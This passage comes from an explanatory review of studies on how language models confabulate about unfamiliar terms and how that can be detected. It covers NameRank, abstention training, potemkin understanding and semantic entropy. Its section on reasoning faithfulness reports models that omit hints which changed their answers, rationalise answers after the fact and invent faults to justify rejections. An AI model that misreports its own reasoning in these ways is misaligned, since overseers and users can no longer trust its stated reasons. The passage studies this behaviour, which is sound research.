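This gives about 41% for DeepSeek and 40% for Qwen, so both models gave an answer in roughly three fifths of the cases where they had noticed that they couldn't. The calculation assumes that models abstain only when they have noticed the problem. Five annotators found no exceptions in a sample of 200 abstentions.

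Their remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains a model to begin its trace by deciding whether the question is answerable. If the model decides it is not, it must stop reasoning and abstain. The researchers first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format and then used reinforcement learning. They compared the results with those from reinforcement learning alone and from prompting the model to check for missing information first.

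| Model and method | Detected (%) | Abstained (%) | Correct on answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B, unchanged | 45.3 | 18.6 | 91.8 |
| With the prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 89.1 |
| With reinforcement learning alone | 64.7 | 52.7 | 90.3 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking, unchanged | 52.9 | 21.1 | 97.5 |
| With the prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 94.0 |
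| With reinforcement learning alone | 69.4 | 63.6 | 96.1 |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9 | 72.4 | 93.4 |

(For Qwen with reinforcement learning alone, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 77.8% instead.)

After Judge-Then-Solve training, both models abstained almost every time they detected a problem, partly because the training rewards a model for ending its trace as soon as it judges the question unanswerable. Qwen detected hardly more problems after training than it did with the prompt, and it still missed more than a quarter of them. Training also lowered both models' accuracy on answerable questions by about four or five percentage points.

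Like the reward that Shi and colleagues used, this one gives a model no incentive to say that it doesn't know an obscure real term. It even deducts a point for abstaining on an answerable question, but none for a wrong answer.

### Errors that survive second thoughts

Reasoning models often stop to question what they have written, which might reveal that an answer is a guess. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* with questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols, whose contents are easy to verify. Some questions were accurate, and others contained three false statements.

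A question containing false statements is a little like one about an invented term, because both have a false premise. The model consistently gave answers that the study classed as hallucinations to 484 of 863 such questions, and consistently rejected the errors in only 92. In some traces, the model correctly identified a planted error but then invented further facts to support it. In the traces that ended in hallucinations, the model added an average of 5.25 false claims to the three in the question.

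On the accurate questions, traces behind wrong answers contained about twice as many moments of reflection as traces behind right answers (9.3 against 4.4). They also had 2.2 times as many hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "maybe". Some of this difference is because they were longer, but they also had more hedging words per 100 tokens (about 2.6 against 1.6).

Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection strengthens errors, but their counts don't establish this, because a hard question could cause both more reflection and more mistakes. Their editing experiment is better evidence that errors are hard to remove. They corrected a mistake in a trace and let the model continue. The model accepted 71.8% of the corrections, but the hallucination was reversed in only 22.5% of cases. In many of the others, the model introduced new false claims later in the trace.

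### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Post-hoc rationalisation, reasoning written to support an answer reached in some other way, doesn't always mean that the answer is a guess. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned this explanation from human writing but developed its own way of adding. Claude calculated the answer correctly but described a method it hadn't used.

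Tests for post-hoc reasoning have the same limitation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If later sentences no longer change the answer, the model had probably settled on it already. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, instead compare the probability of the answer with the trace, p₁, and without it, p₀:

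necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) ÷ −(log p₁ + log p₀)

If the answer has a probability of 90% with the trace and 1% without it, necessity is about 0.96, so the model needed the trace. If the probabilities are 90% and 88%, necessity is about 0.10. A low score may be a sign of knowledge, because a model that knows what conjunctivitis is would give the same answer without a trace. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model's initial belief was strong.

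A more direct approach is to give the model a known reason to change its answer and check whether it mentions using it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). When reinforcement learning made models use hints more, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

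Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example by attributing it to a Stanford professor. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning trace openly depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints' influence 74.8% of the time on this test, nearly twice the rate in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more generous standard for what counts as acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. The rates therefore don't measure a fixed property of the model, but even at the higher rate, R1 did not acknowledge the influence about a quarter of the time.

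Young also searched the traces and the final answers for words related to the hint, such as "professor". The table shows the results for six of the models.

| Model | Trace openly depends on the hint (%) | Hint words in trace (%) | Hint words in answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
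| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

Across all 12 models, about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers contained these words. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise. Much of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the model to select one option, not to explain what had influenced it, so a short answer might leave out almost everything in the trace. The trace is still clearly the better place to look, but it can mention a hint without acknowledging that the model used it. Qwen3.5-27B's traces nearly always contained hint words, but the judge found that they openly depended on the hint only about two thirds of the time.

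Arcuschin and colleagues looked for post-hoc rationalisation without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar is south of the river. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the correct answers are no and yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no to the reversed question 126 times out of 200. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade someone who saw only one of the questions.

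They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These low rates are encouraging but don't show that the remaining traces are accurate, because the test detects only contradictory answers.

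Arcuschin and colleagues accept that the reversed wording might also have led a model to recall different facts, which it then used honestly. In a median of 52% of the unfaithful pairs, the model's stated facts changed but its type of argument did not. In 18%, however, it used the same facts and changed the argument, which different recall can't explain. The researchers also found that a model's internal activity partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the model began reasoning.

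They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a budget of 1,024 thinking tokens, gave at least one "unknown" response, such as declining for lack of information, on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%. The model may have recalled some real facts with more reasoning, but on some questions it invented reasons for answering yes or no. About 80% of the unfaithful pairs at the larger budget included a question that the model had answered with "unknown" at least once at the smaller budget.

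### From test questions to unfamiliar terms

Traces contain usable signs of doubt. When Gu and colleagues gave unchanged models unanswerable questions, about a fifth of the final answers contained a warning, compared with about half of the traces. Arcuschin and colleagues argue that traces are more useful for discounting an answer than for certifying one. That seems right for unfamiliar terms. A sentence like "I can't place this term" is a good reason to distrust the definition that follows, but a reader shouldn't trust a definition just because the trace has no such sentence, since about half of the traces on unanswerable questions contained no sign that the model had noticed anything wrong.

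It is less clear how often models raise the same doubts about questions they can answer. Gu and colleagues report detection rates only for questions that lacked information. In Lu and colleagues' study, even the traces behind correct answers contained an average of 17 hedging words, so a reader can't treat every "maybe" as a warning. A specific doubt about whether the term exists should be more informative, though none of these studies tested that.

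The hint experiments work because the researchers know which outside cue changed the answer. With an unfamiliar term, the cue is often part of the term itself. If a trace splits "levamisole dermatitis" into a drug and a skin inflammation, it may accurately describe how the model inferred the meaning. Helpful context is a greater concern. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The lecture on digestion is a helpful hint, so a model might well omit it from its stated reasons.

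There is also reason to expect worse traces on unfamiliar terms than on the questions in these tests. Arcuschin and colleagues removed obscure people, places and works from their set, and *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely when a model's initial belief was weak. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found a related decline in small models trained on made-up arithmetic word problems. The training traces were all valid and used at most 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid traces, and more than half of those traces had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in some steps. The study tested whether the traces were valid, not whether they matched the models' internal computation, and the models were only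 about the size of GPT-2, from 2019. But it shows that traces can become less reliable on unfamiliar problems even when training does not encourage concealment.

A trace can also be accurate about one claim and misleading about the next. The model could correctly write that it inferred the term's meaning from its parts, then present an invented date as a memory. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this mixture because they record only whether the answer letter changed. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) finds that about a quarter of papers on chain-of-thought reasoning treat it as a way of interpreting models, and recommends further verification before relying on it for that.

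Many users never see the full trace. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed a summary written by a model. Anthropic and Google have done the same with some of their models. A summary could reduce "I can't place this term, and it may not exist" to "considering what the term means", which would remove the only useful warning. Both Gu et al. and Young used open-weight models, whose full reasoning they could read, so their results don't show how much of a model's doubt a summary would keep.

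## Counting only facts that cannot be guessed: the NameRank test

An answer may contain evidence of where it came from even when the reasoning trace can't show this. A model can guess that a software researcher "has published widely", but it is unlikely to guess the name of that person's doctoral supervisor. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces NameRank, a test based on this difference. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 entities, including people, software tools, research papers and companies, with reasoning switched on wherever a model offered it.

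### The question and the scoring rule

Each model got one open question per entity, asking what it knew about the name. The question included brief context, such as a person's role, employer and field, to rule out namesakes. The prompt told the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the entity, and to keep its answer to about 150 words. A quiz question about a single fact would be less fair, because a model may know other facts about the person but not that one.

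Gemini 3 Flash then judged each answer against a reference profile, which Li and Shi compiled from sources such as bibliographic databases, competition records and Wikipedia. An answer counts as recognition if it contains at least one specific fact that is true of this entity, that a model would be unlikely to guess, and that doesn't follow from the context. The judge may use its own knowledge to confirm or reject a claim, but a plausible claim that it can't confirm earns nothing. An entity's score is the share of models that recognise it:

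NameRank = models that recognise the entity ÷ 36

Tianshou, a software library for reinforcement learning, scored 0.78 because 28 of the 36 models recognised it. Only eight recognised its author, Jiayi Weng, who scored 0.22. Tools outscored their creators in seven of ten such pairs. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the model knows your project not you* pointed out that this is unsurprising if the pairs were chosen by starting from well-known tools. Winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics averaged 0.98 and ordinary working researchers 0.40, but gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged only 0.12.

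### One biography, sentence by sentence

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, is a good example because he asked roughly 30 models for his biography and marked the false statements (Monperrus, 2026, *MonperrusBench*). The illustrative biography below combines true details with errors that models made. Suppose the question described him as "a software researcher at KTH".

| Sentence | Credit? | Reason |
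|---|---|---|
| "Martin Monperrus is a software researcher at KTH." | No | It repeats the context. |
| "His work helps developers write more reliable programs, and he has published widely." | No | It would fit most software researchers. |
| "He studied in France." | No | It is true, but his name suggests it. |
| "He took his doctorate at the University of Rennes 1 under Jean-Marc Jézéquel." | Yes | It is true and very hard to guess. |
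| "He finished it in 2007." | No | He finished in 2008. Three models gave 2007. |
| "He later won a grant from the European Research Council." | No | He didn't. Three models gave him this honour. |

The sentence about Rennes would be enough for the whole answer to count as recognition, despite the two false statements after it. A positive verdict therefore shows that a model has stored something about a person, but the biography it gives may still be inaccurate. The small Bielik models that identified Robert Lewandowski and then credited him with false honours would probably pass too.

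Some details are also easier to guess than others. Models gave 2007 and 2009 for Monperrus's doctorate, so a model with only approximate information about when he studied could have produced the correct year, 2008, by luck. A long answer also has more chances to include a lucky guess. If an answer contains five invented details, each with an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 41%. The chance that two particular details are both right is 1%. NameRank requires only one correct fact, but anyone checking a single answer would do better to look for two.

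### Fictional people and papers

To measure how often lucky guesses earn credit, Li and Shi included 45 fictional entities, which work like the foils in over-claiming questionnaires. Each had a context and a made-up reference profile like those of the real entities. A fictional entity can score above zero only if a guess matches its made-up profile or the judge makes a mistake.

Fictional people and artifacts scored 0.02 or less in every group. Fictional papers scored 0.06, because a title such as "Curriculum Distillation Under Label Scarcity" reveals the topic and hints at where the paper might have appeared. The term "levamisole dermatitis" has the same weakness. There were only four fictional papers, so the 0.06 is a rough figure.

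These controls show that invented details rarely earn points, but not how often the models invented them, because a wholly invented biography and an answer of "unknown" both score zero.

Li and Shi also found that the entity explained 56% of the variance in the verdicts and the model 9%, so the verdict depended far more on whom the question was about than on which model answered it. The model's share would probably be larger for a narrower range of entities, since this set runs from Nobel laureates, whom nearly every model recognises, to engineers whose names appear only in long author lists.

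Scores based on models' own confidence seem to depend more on which model is asked. The hobby website *A small experiment in language-model memory* asked 13 models how well they knew various people, and the models' average confidence ranged from about 18 to about 90 out of 100.

### Why similar text is not enough

Measuring how closely an answer resembles the reference profile would take less computation. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and a program compares the lists. Li and Shi tried this on the answers models gave when they did not decline. Similarity to the reference averaged 0.88 for answers that earned recognition and 0.80 for the rest, but the two groups overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them.

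An invented biography can still be on the right topic. Qwen3-32B wrote that Monperrus earned a doctorate at the University of Lille with a thesis on genetic algorithms. His real thesis, at Rennes, was on model-driven software engineering. Both versions describe a software researcher trained in France, so an embedding model would probably place them close together.

Li and Shi also tried grading answers by how much of the reference profile they covered, but this rewarded models for repeating the question. When the context named a creator's best-known tool, models repeated the name and scored higher. Under the stricter rule, naming the tool changed recognition by an average of −0.01 across 11 creators.

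*A NameRank Case Study of Jarrett Ye and FSRS* (2026), a report written by GPT-5.6 Sol, found a different result for Ye, who helped develop FSRS, a method for scheduling flashcard reviews. Fourteen of 37 models recognised him from a context that left out FSRS, and 28 did when the context called him its creator. The cue may have helped models recall real facts about Ye, or models that knew only FSRS may have mentioned that the flashcard program Anki includes it, and the judge may have counted that as knowledge of Ye.

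### Models that decline and models that always answer

Some of the 36 models often declined to describe obscure names, replying "unknown", while others always produced a confident biography. Models gave 128,349 answers without declining, and 43,831 of these (about 34%) contained no fact that earned credit. This percentage is not a confabulation rate, because it includes vague but harmless answers and leaves out answers that mixed one correct fact with several inventions.

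Suppose two models each recognise 30 of 100 people. The first answers "unknown" for the remaining 70, while the second invents a biography for each. Both contribute equally to the NameRank scores, although the second is much more likely to mislead a user. Li and Shi record refusals separately, and a study of confabulation using the test would need both figures.

Counting errors alone has the opposite weakness. In Monperrus's ranking, 13 of the 33 entries contained no false statements, but at least six of those 13 used phrases such as "I don't have". The shortest answer of all was among them. Some of these models may have avoided errors mainly by saying little.

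NameRank doesn't show whether reasoning makes recognition or invention more likely, because Li and Shi did not run the same models with reasoning off.

### Asking models what they recognise

Asking a model whether it knows something would be simpler. Li and Shi tested this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 400 real entities and 30 fictional ones. They showed each model 3,350 pairs and asked which entity in each pair it knew more about. The model could also answer that it knew both equally well or recognised neither.

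They turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength s:

chance of choosing A over B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If A's strength is three times B's, the model should choose A 75% of the time. (Li and Shi used a version that allows for ties.)

The average of the three models' rankings correlated at about 0.83 with the entities' NameRank scores. For a single model, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.61. The three rankings also agreed closely with one another, at about 0.90. But among the entities that a model knew, its ranking was unrelated to how well it had described them, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.04. Li and Shi conclude that the models were reporting how famous a name is, not what they knew about it.

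The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Each model's knowledge of an entity was measured from a single answer, graded by how well it matched the reference profile. That grade depends heavily on which facts the profile contains, and Li and Shi say that such scores are not a good scale for comparing depth of knowledge between entities. Even a model with accurate self-knowledge might therefore have shown no correlation.

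Other results suggest that the models had some self-knowledge. When a model knew only one entity in a pair, it chose that one 63% to 74% of the time and the unknown one only 9% to 14%. Fame could explain much of that, but in a few pairs the unknown entity was more famous. A model relying on fame alone should have chosen it, but the models did so in at most 9% of these cases and often said that they recognised neither. There were only 14 to 69 such pairs per model, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

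The models were very good at rejecting fictional names. In 684 comparisons between a fictional entity and one the model knew, they preferred the fictional one only once. When both entities were fictional, they answered "neither" at least 95% of the time. However, the models were free to reject a name, as they were in PhantomBench's existence questions. They might still explain a fictional name if a question was worded as if the entity existed.

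### What a "yes" is worth

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known hopeful result on this question. Models were trained on records of their own successes and failures to predict the probability that they would answer a given question correctly, so the prediction was not an ordinary reply to "Do you know this?" This worked well on the kinds of question used in training, but the probabilities were often unreliable on new kinds.

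Kadavath and colleagues also warned that a model might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than whether it could answer correctly. When they compared two models of similar ability with different training data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, found that the warning was justified. Before testing 20 models on questions from six benchmarks, they asked each model whether it could answer them. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how often they said yes. The average of all the models' replies predicted which questions Claude 3 Haiku would answer correctly better than Haiku's own replies did, even when it was asked 20 times (AUROC of 0.75 against 0.62, where 0.5 is chance).

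Reasoning models looked better on maths, but only because many of them solved the problem in the trace before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge. A user may not mind, since the model has at least tried to recall facts about a term before saying "yes". But according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), long reasoning traces can make models worse at judging their own answers even as the answers improve.

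Models may also contain information about their knowledge that their replies don't use. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. On factual questions where two models differed, a model's own activity was about 5% more informative than the other model's, but it had no such advantage in maths. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy in 10 models until fine-tuning strengthened the relation, so training can apparently make stated confidence more useful.

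A related question is whether models can predict their own behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about AI agents in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did.

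So a model's "yes" to "Do you know this?" is mostly evidence that the name is well known. That answer is a reason to ask for specific facts and check them, as NameRank does.

### How much depends on the judge

Li and Shi had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 judge 538 of the answers again. Claude's verdicts matched Gemini's 94% of the time, and GPT-5.1's matched 84%. All three ranked the groups of entities in nearly the same order, so comparisons between groups don't depend much on the judge.

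Individual verdicts depend on which model is judging, especially for obscure people, where a reader would most want a reliable verdict. Gemini credited 42% of the answers about little-known researchers, while GPT-5.1 credited only 18%. The gap was much smaller in proportion for well-known machine-learning methods, where Gemini credited 95% and GPT-5.1 credited 77%.

The reference profile can also cause scoring errors. A model gets no credit for a true but obscure fact if the profile omits it and the judge can't confirm it. The model can also get credit for repeating a falsehood that appears in the profile. For example, if the profile were compiled from the bixonimania papers, answering "1 in 90,000" would look like knowledge of a real disease.

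Rewording the question had little effect on the overall results, with models recognising between 50% and 53% of a sample of entities across four wordings. But about one in ten individual verdicts changed between any two wordings, so a single answer is unreliable evidence of what a model knows.

Finally, NameRank tests recognition, which requires much less than understanding. A model could name the author of Tianshou without being able to explain when to use it.

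### Testing a single term

A reader can apply the same rule to one unfamiliar term in a few minutes:

1. **Ask an open question with search turned off.** Start a new chat, give the term and its general field, and invite the model to say "unknown". Leave out any definition, and don't name the people or works connected with the term.
2. **Cross out whatever the model could have guessed.** For Tianshou, "a tool for reinforcement learning" goes if the question mentioned reinforcement learning. For "levamisole dermatitis", "a skin inflammation caused by levamisole" goes because the words already suggest it. If it is hard to tell what is guessable, ask about an invented term of the same form and cross out anything that appears in both answers.
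3. **Check at least two of the specific claims that remain.** Names, titles and unusual details are better than years. Look them up in a reliable source, not by asking the same model, and make sure that the source concerns the same thing and not a namesake.
4. **Repeat the question in new chats with different wording.** A correct detail that keeps coming back is better evidence than one that appears once. Repetition doesn't replace checking, because a model can repeat the same false detail.
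5. **Ask separately whether the model knows the term.** Park and colleagues told models to answer "Yes" only if they were sure. If a model says "No" here but explained the term confidently in another chat, that is a good reason to distrust the explanation.

Two correct, specific details are good evidence that the model has stored something about the term. The other sentences in the answer could still be wrong, so a reader who intends to rely on them should check them too.

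If an explanation contains no specific facts that couldn't be guessed, it may still be right, but the reader should treat it as a guess. This holds even if the term appears online, because a model can fail to learn a name that was in its training text. Li and Shi found that models trained after the publication of GPT-5's system card recognised its listed authors 4% of the time, compared with 5% for models trained before it.

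## Testing understanding by use and by repetition

A model that has stored facts about a term and can define it correctly may still be unable to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then had to complete a poem in that scheme with a word that rhymed with "out", it chose "soft". In a separate question, it seemed to recognise that the two words don't rhyme.

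### Thirty-two concepts

The study covers 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They range from the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy to accismus, which means pretending to refuse something one wants. Seven models each defined all 32 concepts. Only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and all seven are now old. Mancoridis and colleagues graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct.

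They then gave the models three kinds of task:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- **Producing:** writing a new example that meets certain constraints.
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, such as filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong for concepts it has defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The classification figure is doubled, because a model could get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so the models actually misclassified about 28% of the examples. (In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues print 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but the seven figures above it average 0.55.)

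DeepSeek-R1 was no better overall than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. Its rate was lower for classifying (0.47 against 0.57), about the same for producing (0.39 against 0.38), and higher for editing (0.52 against 0.36).

### Why a definition is better evidence in a person

Teachers infer a lot from a few exam answers. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haikus that way, so a single question exposes the mistake.

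They call a set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding of a concept a keystone. Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, which labels each possible definition or example x as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a human might hold:

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must understand the whole concept. This inference relies on people misunderstanding a concept only in certain ways. If a model can define a haiku correctly but still writes lines of five, eight and five syllables, it misunderstands the concept in a way people don't, and its correct answers to the keystone questions don't show that it understands. An exam designed for people is then a poor test of the model's understanding, even if the model scores highly.

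A wrong answer could also come from a consistent but slightly mistaken idea of the concept. To test for this, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then asked them, in a separate query, whether it was an example. In another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to benchmark questions they had got right, and then graded the answers. The published scores are doubled in the same way as the classification rate, so the table halves them.

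| Model | Disagreed with its own example (%) | Misgraded its own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 | 23 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8 | 33 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1.5 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2 | 25 |

The reasoning models were much more consistent about their own examples but did worse at grading, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some of the disagreements come from bad grading rather than bad answers. In one published case, Claude correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not agree with its own answer.

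### Objections to the study

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The study it criticises has no human comparison group, so it can't show that people would do better, although it includes some model errors that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. The objection weakens the claim that the models' pattern of answers is unlike any human's. It also makes a model's definition even weaker evidence of understanding, because even people can recite definitions they don't understand.

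The post also objects that doubling the rates makes them look larger, and it halves all of them. Halving is correct for classification, but the study didn't double the rates for producing and editing, so those failure rates remain 40%.

Those two rates have other problems. In the literary tasks, each prompt for a new example combined the concept with a theme, a required word and a rule of form, such as using no adjectives. The psychology prompts asked for two biases and the absence of a third. A model could understand the concept and still fail one of the extra conditions. The post also mocks the use of Reddit posts to test the psychological biases. A majority of three psychologists decided the label for each Reddit post, but whether a stranger's complaint shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion. The rhyme and game theory examples are more convincing because anyone can check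 them.

### Newer reasoning models

The closest repetition with 2026 reasoning models uses visual puzzles instead of words. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) starts from ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. It adds five other uses of the same rule: writing it as a program, recognising pairs that follow it, making a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working backwards from a result.

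GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles, and two other models solved fewer. The five models passed all five extra tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and each model's score was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than on the ordinary puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved one puzzle in the ordinary way but failed every other use of the puzzle's rule.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five independent tests 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. But Beger and colleagues found that models often contradicted a rule they had written as a correct program, which arithmetic can't explain. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more. The puzzles also require a model to learn a rule from examples rather than recall what a term means.

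Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions of real terms from an international standard and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. They then asked models whether each definition was correct. The last column of the table shows d′, calculated from their results with the formula from the over-claiming research. A higher d′ means the model was better at separating correct definitions from faulty ones.

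| Model | Accepted correct definitions (%) | Accepted faulty definitions (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.2 | 3.9 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 16.3 | 3.8 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 37.8 | 5.6 | 1.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 74.6 | 37.0 | 0.99 |

Most of the models caught so many faulty definitions because they rejected nearly everything. Ejaz and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't consistently help, but GPT-5.2 distinguished correct from faulty definitions better with reasoning on. The models often justified their rejections with confabulated faults. In a sample of 50 correct definitions that each model had rejected, the objection was unsound in 38% of cases for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 88% for Opus.

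Some rejections may have been reasonable, though. The printed prompt has a slot for the definition but not for the term, and a definition can be hard to judge without its term.

"Standby redundancy" is the use of spare parts that stay switched off until a failure occurs in a primary element. Ejaz and colleagues deleted "in a primary element" from this definition, and GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened version. But its explanation described a failure of the primary element, which restored the missing words. GPT-5.2 evidently had the full definition but didn't use it to detect the omission.

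### Asking the same question many times

Testing by use requires someone who can judge the examples, but testing by repetition doesn't, because it only measures whether a model's answers agree with one another. The best-known repetition test, semantic entropy, comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar et al., *Nature*, 2024). Three of the paper's four authors had described an earlier form in 2023. The 2024 paper limits "confabulation" to wrong answers that are also arbitrary, and semantic entropy is designed to detect those.

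The simplest form of the calculation, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, has three steps. First, ask the question K times with some randomness in the output. Second, group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so that differences in wording don't count. A second, smaller language model usually makes that judgement. Third, divide the size of each group by K to get its share p, and calculate:

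H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, the unit of H is the nat. Suppose a model explains the invented saying "the bicycle eats first" ten times. Four answers are about eating enough before a ride, three are about learning balance, two are about maintaining equipment and one is about generosity. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so:

H = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 1.28 nats

If all ten answers agree, they form one group with a share of 1, and H = 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0. If all ten have different meanings, H reaches its maximum of about 2.30. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, H was about 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

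H can be high even when a model isn't guessing. A word with two real meanings, such as "bond", could give 0.69 if the answers were evenly split between finance and chemistry. Ten replies of "I don't know" would give a low H because they agree, even though the model has no answer.

For long explanations, the calculation works better on one claim at a time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) does this by drawing 25 answers and sorting them by whether each supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If an explanation contains a correct definition and an invented date, the definition could then get a low score and the date a high one.

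Semantic entropy is still a standard method. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares ways of detecting hallucinations, includes it, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as able to detect some hallucinations. Later researchers have trained probes that estimate it from a model's activations, without having to generate many answers.

### The same wrong answer every time

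Repeating a question can't reveal that an answer is wrong if the answer never changes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in 15 further attempts. They tested semantic entropy on four ordinary models with trivia and science questions. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between attempts and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

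The second result follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an H of about zero, and no correct answer can score lower, so semantic entropy can't separate the two. In larger Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The errors that remain in a strong model may therefore be the ones that repetition is worst at detecting.

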